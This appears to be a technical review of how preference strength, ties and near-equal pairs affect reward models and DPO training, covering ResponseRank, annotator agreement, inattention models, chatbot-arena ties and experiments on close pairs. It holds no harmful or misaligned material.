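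In simulations with five artificial annotators who worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Its advantage was smallest when a drift-diffusion process generated both choices and response times: the distance correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.56, and accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. When the response times came from a less noisy process and the choices contained some errors, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8%.

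Grouping by annotator was essential. Ranking answers from different annotators together lowered the distance correlation to between 0.33 and 0.42, well below that of Bradley-Terry without any times. Shuffling the times at random lowered it further, to between 0.23 and 0.27. Using a misleading signal of preference strength can therefore give worse results than using no strength signal.

A smaller set of experiments trained policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, using the true difference in reward as the strength signal. The policies trained with ResponseRank earned higher final rewards in three of the four tasks. With only five runs for each method, most of the differences were within the margin of error.

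### What happened with real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a test on human judgments from MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers and 227 annotators. Four people judged each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each annotator said which answer was better and whether the preference was clear or slight, and the dataset also records how long each judgment took. To imitate an ordinary preference dataset, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgment for each pair. They left out ties, which made up about 26% of the judgments.

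To calculate agreement, they gave each clear preference a weight of 1 and each slight preference 0.5, subtracted the total for one answer from the total for the other, and divided by four. If three annotators clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the agreement is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

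| Strength signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Random order | 76.3% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 80.0% | 55.6% |

Agreement between annotators added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Response time did no better than a random order, and both were about five points worse than using no strength signal.

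Part of the reason is that the response times covered much more than the choice. Annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their preferences during that time. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05. So even the weak relationship between time and agreement arose partly because longer texts took longer to read and produced slightly less agreement.

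Response times might be more useful if annotators only had to click on the better answer. But the times would still include reading, and annotators can also slow down because they are tired or because each answer has a strong point that the other lacks. In the last case, a slow choice may be a difficult one between things the annotator cares about a great deal.

Stated strength had only two labels, clear and slight, so ResponseRank could rank a comparison only by pairing a clear preference with a slight one from the same annotator. Because there were more slight preferences than clear ones, a third of the comparisons had no partner and added nothing beyond the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

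Random rankings lowered the RewardBench 2 score, so the gain from using agreement was not just a side effect of training on rankings. The ranking method also made better use of agreement than the Bradley-Terry loss did. Using agreement to set the target probabilities in that loss raised the score by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Measuring agreement takes many more judgments, though. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgments instead of one, or about 2.8 times as many in total. A developer with the same budget could have collected single judgments on many more pairs, and the experiment doesn't show which approach would be better.

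### Whether agreement measures strength

Agreement depends on both how many annotators prefer an answer and how strongly they prefer it. If four annotators all slightly prefer A, the agreement is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if three clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, although everyone in the second group has a stronger preference. Two clear votes for each answer give an agreement of zero, as do four ties.

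The method can also overstate the strength of a dissenting annotator's preference, because it infers that strength from how much the annotators agree. If three annotators clearly prefer A and the randomly chosen judgment comes from the fourth, who slightly prefers B, ResponseRank treats this preference for B as strong. Kaufmann and colleagues tried giving such judgments a negative strength. This did slightly better on new pairs from MultiPref and slightly worse on RewardBench 2, but such judgments were rare.

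The gain from using agreement may come more from reliable labels than from strong preferences. When four annotators agree, most people would probably share any one annotator's judgment, but when they are split, a single judgment is close to a coin flip. Giving split pairs smaller gaps stops the model from learning too much from arbitrary labels, whatever the individual annotators felt. This would help a reward model pick the better answer even if agreement were unrelated to how much better it was. MultiPref has no true values to check the sizes of the learned gaps against, so the higher benchmark score is compatible with either explanation.

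## Whether a weak or tied answer means that the options are equally good

People can split evenly between two options even when one is much better, if the difference is hard to see. The methods described so far treat an even split as a sign that the options are close in value. For example, a chatbot's answer may be fluent but subtly wrong, and an annotator in a hurry may check only its length, format and tone. Xing builds a model of annotation around this possibility.

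### The attention multiplier

The model adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(η + βd))).

Here d is the true gap, the one a person would see after weighing all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β determines how much that gap affects the choice and can differ from pair to pair. The default η is a pull towards one option that is unrelated to its value, such as a habit of picking the first answer.

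The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory that people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In the theory, β is one divided by the cost of information, so the gap has less effect when the evidence is harder to check. Xing offers the formula as a simplified description of annotators that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

If there is no default, people choose A 52.5% of the time when A is better by 0.1 and β is 1, and also when A is better by 5 and β is 0.02. As with the multiplier θ for each annotator, we can learn only the product of β and d from choices, however many we collect. If the default is unknown too, we can't even learn which option is better. People would also choose A 52.5% of the time if B were better by 2, β were 1, and they had a default of 2.1 towards A.

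Low attention also makes votes less informative. Suppose we know that one option is better by 5 and want to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound implies that we need at least 325 votes if β is 0.02, but at least four if β is 0.2. Getting annotators to look more carefully could therefore help more than collecting hundreds of extra votes.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

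If β varies between pairs, a Bradley-Terry model can rank options wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. A might be a long technical answer, and B and C short ones. People can easily compare B with C, but comparing either with A takes effort.

| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Share choosing the better answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
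|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

When people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their total number of wins. Suppose each pair gets 1,000 votes. A wins 599 against B and 599 against C, for a total of 1,198, while B wins 401 against A and 881 against C, for a total of 1,282. The model therefore scores B at 1.11, A at 0.98 and C at 0. B ranks first because it beat C by a wide margin, although most people prefer A to B. More votes in the same proportions would not change this, but a dataset with many more comparisons between A and B would put A first.

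Votes like these conflict detectably with the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the example, that sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4.

### Looking for hidden differences in real data

Xing searched for such mismatches in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. He left out ties, which were 31% of the votes, and then pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

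The mismatch is real but tiny. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after a correction for sampling error, while a completely unpredictable vote carries one bit. When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence for it weakened (p = 0.06). Inattention is only one possible cause. Pooling votes from many people who asked different questions can create the same mismatches even if everyone pays full attention. The analysis therefore doesn't show how often people miss large differences.

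His second case study used an older experiment in which the true gaps were known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity varied by a factor of six. When one bar was a single step better, the fitted curves put the probability of choosing it at 61% for the least sensitive person and 94% for the most sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while a response time carried 0.035 bits.

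People also favored the bar they looked at longer. Looking at a bar for one more second was associated with about as large a shift towards it as one more step of quality, but people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

Xing concludes that response times could help to separate near-ties from large differences that people fail to see. The experiment supports only part of this, since it showed that people chose faster when a plainly visible difference was larger. An annotator who overlooks a dangerous error in a chatbot's answer has no reason to decide faster, so the choice may take as long as it would for a true tie. In the MultiPref data, where annotators had long texts to read, response times did no better than random numbers.

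### What ties mean in chatbot arenas

Two studies of chatbot arenas disagree about why people declare ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that ties are more common between closely matched chatbots. Across 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each, the share of ties correlated at −0.575 with the winner's margin. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that ties depend mostly on the question.

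Arena rating systems move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. Tang and colleagues went through three datasets in chronological order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. When they skipped the updates after draws, accuracy improved by between 0.5% and 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict the draws. With Bradley-Terry ratings of search chatbots, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

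GPT-4.1 also rated 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as expected from the wins and losses on the easiest questions, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Across all 106,000 votes in the main dataset, the difference between the chatbots' ratings had little effect on how often people voted for a draw. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

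The studies conflict partly because they count different things. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* has one data point for each pair of chatbots, averaged over hundreds of questions, so the effect of any particular question disappears. Tang and colleagues look at single votes, where the question can matter. But this doesn't explain why they found almost no effect of closeness. In the first study, close pairs tied almost twice as often as pairs overall, and a difference that large should be visible in single votes too.

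The choice of data explains more. In the 34 pairs, the better chatbot typically won 82% of the decisive votes. In the main dataset of Tang and colleagues, the higher-rated chatbot won only about 61%, so most of the chatbots being compared were close in quality. If equally good chatbots tie in a third of votes, Davidson's formula gives a tie rate of 32.8% for chatbots that split the decisive votes 61–39. We would therefore expect a nearly flat relationship in this dataset even if closeness does affect ties. The study of 34 pairs covers a wider range of gaps, but only six of those pairs had a split closer than 60–40.

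The studies may also differ in which votes they count as ties. Tang and colleagues put all ties in one category, which makes up 30% to 40% of the votes in their three datasets. Some arenas let people vote that both answers are bad, and any such votes in these datasets would count as ties.

A more basic problem for reward models is that both studies measure how close the chatbots are, not how close their answers are. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both get it right. A tie is then the correct judgment of the answers but little evidence that the chatbots are equally good. A developer could reasonably ignore ties when ranking chatbots and still use them to train a reward model, which scores answers.

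The results also give some evidence on how often hidden differences cause ties. If people often declared a tie because they couldn't judge the answers, we would expect more ties on the hardest questions. Tang and colleagues found no significant increase there. But people who can't judge the answers may pick the more fluent one instead of declaring a tie, so the data could show a win for an answer with a hidden error.

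Finally, a result can look evenly split because there are too few votes. If people prefer one chatbot 56% of the time, it takes about 730 decisive votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that preference, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*.

### What people do when a pair is close

To see how people handle close pairs, we need to measure the gap between the options separately from people's answers. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) did this in a small experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. Five people watched a video of a target posture and two videos of the robot standing higher or lower than the target, or at a different tilt. For each of 105 pairs, they chose the video closer to the target or answered "Can't decide". The gap was the difference between the two videos' distances from the target, and could be at most about 0.57 in this test.

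At the smallest gaps, people could not decide on about 60% of the pairs, but when they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. Their choices were always right at gaps above 0.3, and they always made a choice at gaps above 0.4.

So people's answers on close pairs still contained information, as long as they could decline to answer. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed on the 60% they declined, their accuracy at the smallest gaps would have fallen from about 80% to 62%.

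People could answer "can't decide" even when the two videos looked different. For example, one robot could be too tall and the other too tilted, with both equally far from the target. People were free to give more weight to height or to tilt, so some answers that the researchers counted as errors may have been reasonable. The test also measured how well people judge distance from a given target, and they may answer differently when asked which they like.

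How often people use such an option varies a lot. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) asked people to compare policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients to treat first. They reported indifference on only 9% of the questions, and 54% of them never reported it. We can't tell from this low rate whether they had clear views on nearly every pair or felt that they ought to take a side on a matter of life and death.

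Another way to study weak answers is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs (68%). They were more consistent on the 46 pairs they had first marked "much better" than on the 29 marked "slightly better", but with so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing their models.

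A slight preference can still carry information when agreement is low. If someone would choose A on 71% of days, two independent choices will match only 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time, which is about what the study found for slight preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing A 71% of the time corresponds to a gap of 0.9. The 74% agreement for strong preferences corresponds to choosing A on 85% of days, and a gap of 1.7. None of the repeated pairs were rated as ties the first time, so the study doesn't show whether people who call two answers equal will do so again.

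### Answers without a settled opinion

Someone who is indifferent between two answers holds the view that they are equally good. Survey researchers call the answers of people who have no view "non-attitudes". In a 1964 study, many people gave close to random answers when asked about the same political issues at different times.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where a person scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the exchanges were identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

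Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) were classified as non-attitudes. Another 14 were preferences that people seemed to have constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

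The 57% is a share of the inconsistent repeats, not of all answers. The classification also depends partly on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues define non-attitudes as responses to content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for a greeting count as non-attitudes almost by definition. Scores may also be less stable than comparisons. A person who can't say whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude one.

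Unsettled answers may not cancel out as random errors do, which would make them matter more. Evidence for this comes from a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. People often gave different ratings to requests with the same meaning, and in 16.7% of these cases the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The less consistent half of the raters rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

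Part of this pattern may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model. But their data show that a developer can't assume unstable answers are spread evenly around the true value.

### Telling indifference from inability to compare

People are sometimes truly indifferent between options. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people chose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices came close to a consistent ranking, and these rankings usually contained more than three cases of indifference between different goods.

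A person who calls two options equal may be unable to weigh them against each other. Philosophers test for this with the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with an example from Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

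In general, the argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

When an annotator calls two chatbot answers equal, researchers could test whether the annotator is indifferent by correcting a mistake in one answer and asking again. An indifferent annotator should now prefer the corrected answer, while someone who couldn't weigh one answer's accuracy against the other's kindness may still have no preference.

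Luce's coffee example shows how this test can go wrong. Suppose a person notices only differences larger than 1, and A is worth 0, B 0.8 and A+ 1.2. The person prefers A+ to A but ties both with B, which suggests that A and B can't be compared, although B is only slightly better. Improving each option in turn avoids this mistake. Here, the person would prefer an improved B, worth 2.0, to the original A, which breaks the tie. If the person notices each improvement on its own but neither breaks the tie, a fixed threshold can't be the explanation. But the threshold may vary, because a correction that is obvious between two versions of one answer may be easy to overlook next to a very different answer.

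Philosophers disagree about what a failed test shows. Some think the options are comparable but we don't know enough about them. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. On this view, "better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it can be indeterminate whether the lawyer's career is better.

Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and she finds it implausible that a small difference in creativity could make a sculptor incomparable to him. She concludes that Mozart is comparable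 to Michelangelo too, though neither is more creative and they aren't exactly equal. Chang (2013) also points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that we can often rank two things without a common unit to measure them. For example, someone may be sure that fairness matters more than pleasure without being able to say how much more.

A reward model can't represent any of these possibilities, because it gives each option a single number. If it scores the two careers equally, and the improved legal career above the original, it will also score the improved legal career above the musical one, and so predict a preference that the person doesn't have.

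*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes another test, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006. If a person would pay a small price to postpone choosing between two options, they count the options as incomparable for that person. An indifferent person has nothing to gain from waiting. However, someone who expects to learn more about the options would also pay, so the test doesn't distinguish incomparability from ignorance.

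### Opposite preferences that cancel out

Even if nobody is indifferent, inattentive or unable to compare, votes can still come out even because strong preferences in opposite directions cancel. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contains a real case. When the chatbots had the standard instructions for using personal details, participants were almost evenly divided overall between answers with and without them, but not for each chatbot:

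| Chatbot | Preferred the answer with personal details | Preferred the answer without | Lead for personal details (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 38.7% | 41.9% | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | −28.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | +11.6 |

The remaining participants' judgments were "about the same".

People liked personal details in answers from two of the chatbots and disliked them in answers from the third. A developer who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that these details make little difference to people.

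Here the opposing groups are answers from different chatbots, and a developer can separate them because the dataset records which chatbot wrote each answer. When the groups are people, the dataset may not record what divides them, but asking in other ways can help. The next table compares three situations that look nearly the same under forced choice. It assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3 when they may declare a tie. In the second row, A is better by 5, but the attention multiplier is only 0.02 until careful study raises it to 1.

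| Situation | Choose A | Make the same choice again | Declare a tie if allowed | Choose A after careful study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone overlooks a large gap | 52% | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Half have a gap of +3 and half −3 | 50% | 91% | 11% | 50% |

Asking the same people twice, or letting them declare a tie, would reveal groups with opposing preferences. Neither method would reveal a difference that annotators overlooked, because people who can't see a difference answer as if there were none. To find it, the developer has to change what annotators notice, for example by giving them more time or a fact-checking tool.

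## Whether training on nearly equal pairs helps or harms

Annotators pick the worse option most often when two options are nearly equal, which is one reason Meta and others discard close pairs. But if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, labels on close pairs carry more information about the size of the gap between the two options than labels on clear pairs do.

### What a single label can teach

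The Fisher information in one label about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the better option. After n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

| True gap | Labels that favour the worse option | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.249 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
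| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 0.47 |

At a gap of zero, the information reaches its maximum of 0.25.

Labels on close pairs can be the most informative about the size of the gap even though they are the most often wrong about its direction, because the wrong labels are evidence that the gap is small. When the gap is 0.1, a hundred labels are enough to show that the options are within a few tenths of each other, but there is still a 27% chance that the majority favours the worse one. When the gap is 3, a single label gives the right direction 95% of the time, but a hundred labels leave the size uncertain by about half a point.

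Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the label's information about features that many pairs share matters more. Suppose the reward of an answer is a weighted sum of its accuracy and style, and the model must learn the two weights, which are both truly 1. If two answers differ only by 0.1 in accuracy, the label's information about the accuracy weight is 0.249 × 0.1², or 0.0025. If one answer leads by 3 in accuracy and trails by 2.9 in style, the reward gap is still 0.1, but the information is 0.249 × 3², or 2.2, provided that the style weight is known. A close pair is therefore informative when large differences offset each other, but provides almost no information when the answers are nearly the same. Among pairs that differ only in accuracy, the most informative have a gap of about 2.4.

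This assumes that people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose instead that annotators favour length, which adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score, and that the longer answer is worse. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 2.5, which preserves the order. But a true gap of 0.1 becomes −0.4, so about 60% of the labels favour the worse answer, and more labels increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

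Random annotator mistakes remove a smaller share of the information from close pairs than from pairs with a large gap. If annotators click the wrong answer a tenth of the time and the model allows for this, the information per label falls from 0.25 to 0.16 at a gap of zero, and from 0.045 to 0.011 at a gap of 3.

### Strong preferences make predictions fragile

A model trained only on clear pairs can make very unreliable predictions about a close one, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. In their example, people choose A over C 99% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 67% would choose A over B. If training slightly overshoots the first figure, at 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives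 99.5%.) If training puts the first figure at 98.01% instead, the prediction falls to 50%. If the training pairs were close to evenly split, an error of one point in one of them would change the prediction by only about one point.

Labeling the close pair directly solves this problem. With a hundred labels on each of the two clear pairs, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 1.2. With two hundred labels comparing A and B, it would be 0.15.

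Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained language models are fragile in the same way. They used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, one animal was preferred to a second in 99% of their comparisons. The researchers varied how often the second was preferred to a third, and never compared the first with the third. Small changes in how often the second was preferred sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. But some of these jumps happened where the formula doesn't predict them, so the formula is only part of the explanation. They conclude that developers must either accept some fragility or weaken strong preferences.

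### When a language model's ratings define "close"

Most experiments on close pairs use DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that DPO gives every pair an initial weight of 1/2, which falls only as the gap the model has learned between the two responses grows. A mislabelled close pair therefore affects the model as much at the start of training as a correctly labelled clear one.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into easy, medium and hard pairs by the difference between language models' ratings of the two answers, with the hard pairs rated most closely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on easy pairs produced the best chatbot, and training on hard pairs produced the worst. Training on hard pairs also progressed more slowly and left a smaller gap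 between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers.

Part of the problem may be "likelihood displacement". DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, and this gap can widen even while both answers become less likely. When the answers are very similar, it is hard to make one less likely without doing the same to the other.

Their method, MixDPO, avoids this by using a different loss for hard pairs. It first trains the model with DPO on the other pairs, from easiest to hardest, and then trains it to imitate the chosen answers from the hard pairs. The table shows how often the Llama model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

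| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, imitating the hardest tenth | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, imitating the hardest quarter | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating the hardest half | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| DPO on 2,000 equally rated pairs, both answers good | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| DPO on 2,000 equally rated pairs, both answers bad | 2.9% | 7.6% |

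After the same DPO stage, imitating the hard answers gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping them or continuing with DPO. But on Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than ordinary DPO, winning 16.6% of comparisons compared with 20.4%.

It's also unclear how much MixDPO learned from the preferences in the hard pairs. Imitation doesn't use the rejected answer, so these pairs served only as examples of good writing. The rejected answers had almost the same ratings and might have worked just as well.

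The last two rows come closest to a test of arbitrary labels, since the ratings gave no reason to prefer either answer. Training on these pairs made the Llama model worse than it was before training. A Mistral model trained the same way improved slightly, from a length-controlled rate of 2.4% to 4.2% with pairs of good answers and 3.3% with pairs of bad ones, so such labels don't always do harm.

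Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, measured the gap between two answers by counting the instructions that only one of them followed. A language model checked each answer against each instruction, such as "use fewer than 200 words". The gap can be much larger than the difference in how many instructions the two answers follow. For example, an answer that follows instructions A, B, C and D follows only one more than an answer that follows D, E and F, but the two differ on five instructions.

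An ordinary pair like this could teach the model to ignore E and F, because the chosen answer does. The researchers therefore reverse the instructions that the chosen answer breaks, for example by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". The chosen answer then follows every instruction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 pairs of each size:

| Instructions on which the answers differ | Instructions followed, SysBench | Requests with every instruction followed, SysBench | Average accuracy over three turns, Multi-IF |
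|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 80.9% | 67.7% | 67.0% |

Pairs that differed on one instruction gave the worst results, although on SysBench pairs that differed on two did as well as pairs that differed on more. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors by the language model that checks the answers. One error can erase a difference of one instruction, but if the difference is three, the better answer still scores higher. Another explanation is that the model can learn about three instructions from a pair with three differences, so the sets of 5,000 pairs with larger differences contained more to learn from.

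Keeping only pairs with large rating gaps also has drawbacks. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the chosen answers stayed near 6, while that of the rejected answers fell from 3.70 to 0.92. Most of the remaining pairs therefore included a very bad answer, of a kind that a good model may rarely need to avoid.

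### When a reward model's scores define "close"

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models to find weak preferences in human data. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and defined the strength of a preference as the average difference between the models' scores for the chosen and the rejected answer. This average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means that the models on average gave a higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected.

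To check these estimates, they had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. They then divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out pairs, models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Models trained on the other tenths did much better. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training.

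The ten models scored the answers in the harmful pairs far apart, in the opposite order to the label, so these pairs were not close. The new models learned almost nothing about order from the pairs that were close, with score differences near zero. The measure of strength is somewhat circular, because the ten models had learned from the same labels. An annotator with unusual but consistent tastes would also produce negative strengths, and GPT-4's judgments might match the majority's.

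Training on only the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences did not give the best results. The training loss fell quickly towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose, which suggests that the model was learning superficial patterns. Label smoothing helped. It treats each label as slightly uncertain, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the gap between the two scores in a pair widens. This is one way to weaken strong preferences, as Xu and Kankanhalli suggest.

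Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also found that difficult pairs do harm, but they attribute the harm to the size of the model being trained. They trained DPO models on half of a dataset and called a pair in the other half difficult if its loss was high. Across four language models and two datasets, training on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked better than training on all of them. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so they doubt that wrong labels were the main cause. Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs, with the best share of the data being 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

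The reversal test rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but not labels that are close to random, since random labels are still random when reversed. Reversing the labels may have failed here and succeeded on HH-RLHF because Gao and colleagues used Argilla-7k, a small dataset chosen for its quality, which probably contains fewer plainly wrong labels.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps under an existing DPO model. On four datasets, training on these pairs beat five other ways of selecting the same amount of data, and it beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

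They argue that small gaps produce larger training steps and less predictable labels, but neither property is enough to make a label useful. A wrong label also produces a large step, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that a model learns nothing from choices between identical options, even though those choices are unpredictable. The DPO-based selection also uses the sign of the gap, so pairs whose labels the DPO model contradicts come first.

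### When the true reward defines "close"

In simulations, researchers can measure how close two options are without relying on another model. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine robot tasks. A program compared the true total rewards of two robot clips and skipped the question of which was better if the difference was below a threshold. Skipped questions were not used to train the reward model.

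CLARIFY learns to place clips on a map so that pairs the program skipped are close together and pairs it answered are far apart. It then selects more pairs at distances where the program is likely to answer. In four tasks, the program could answer 47% to 76% of the questions about these pairs, compared with 13% to 32% when another method chose the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most. Robots trained with CLARIFY also performed better in most tasks.

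A small test with people gave similar results. They answered 100 questions about a walking robot in each of three runs. With CLARIFY, their answers matched the true rewards 87% of the time and the robot scored 421 points, compared with 67% and 266 points with the other method.

Choosing only the clearest questions, however, lowered the success rate from 77.5% to 61.3% at turning a dial and from 68.0% to 48.6% at sweeping an object into a hole. Mu and colleagues think the questions became too similar. This fits Pukdee and colleagues' conclusion that training pairs must cover many kinds of differences, regardless of how large the gaps in preference are.

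Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) tested exact ties in *RENEW*. They used comparisons to train world models, which predict what happens next in an environment, so their labels show which prediction is more realistic, not which outcome is better. A program with access to the correct next step supplied the labels and recorded a tie when two predictions were equally wrong. The researchers either dropped the ties or counted each one as half a vote for each prediction.

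With 10,000 labels in each of three puzzles, keeping the ties made little difference. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it reduced the average error from 0.115 to 0.086 when questions came from randomly chosen situations, but increased it from 0.078 to 0.085 when RENEW concentrated on situations where the model was uncertain. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. These ties were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people overlook a difference or must pick a winner.

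### Which disagreements the measures explain

| What "close" meant | Study | Result for the closest or lowest-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar ratings from a language model | Pang and colleagues | Worst with DPO, useful for imitation |
| Few differences found by a language model | Huang and colleagues | Somewhat worse than other pairs |
| Low or negative gap in a model's scores | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | No use near zero, harmful when negative |
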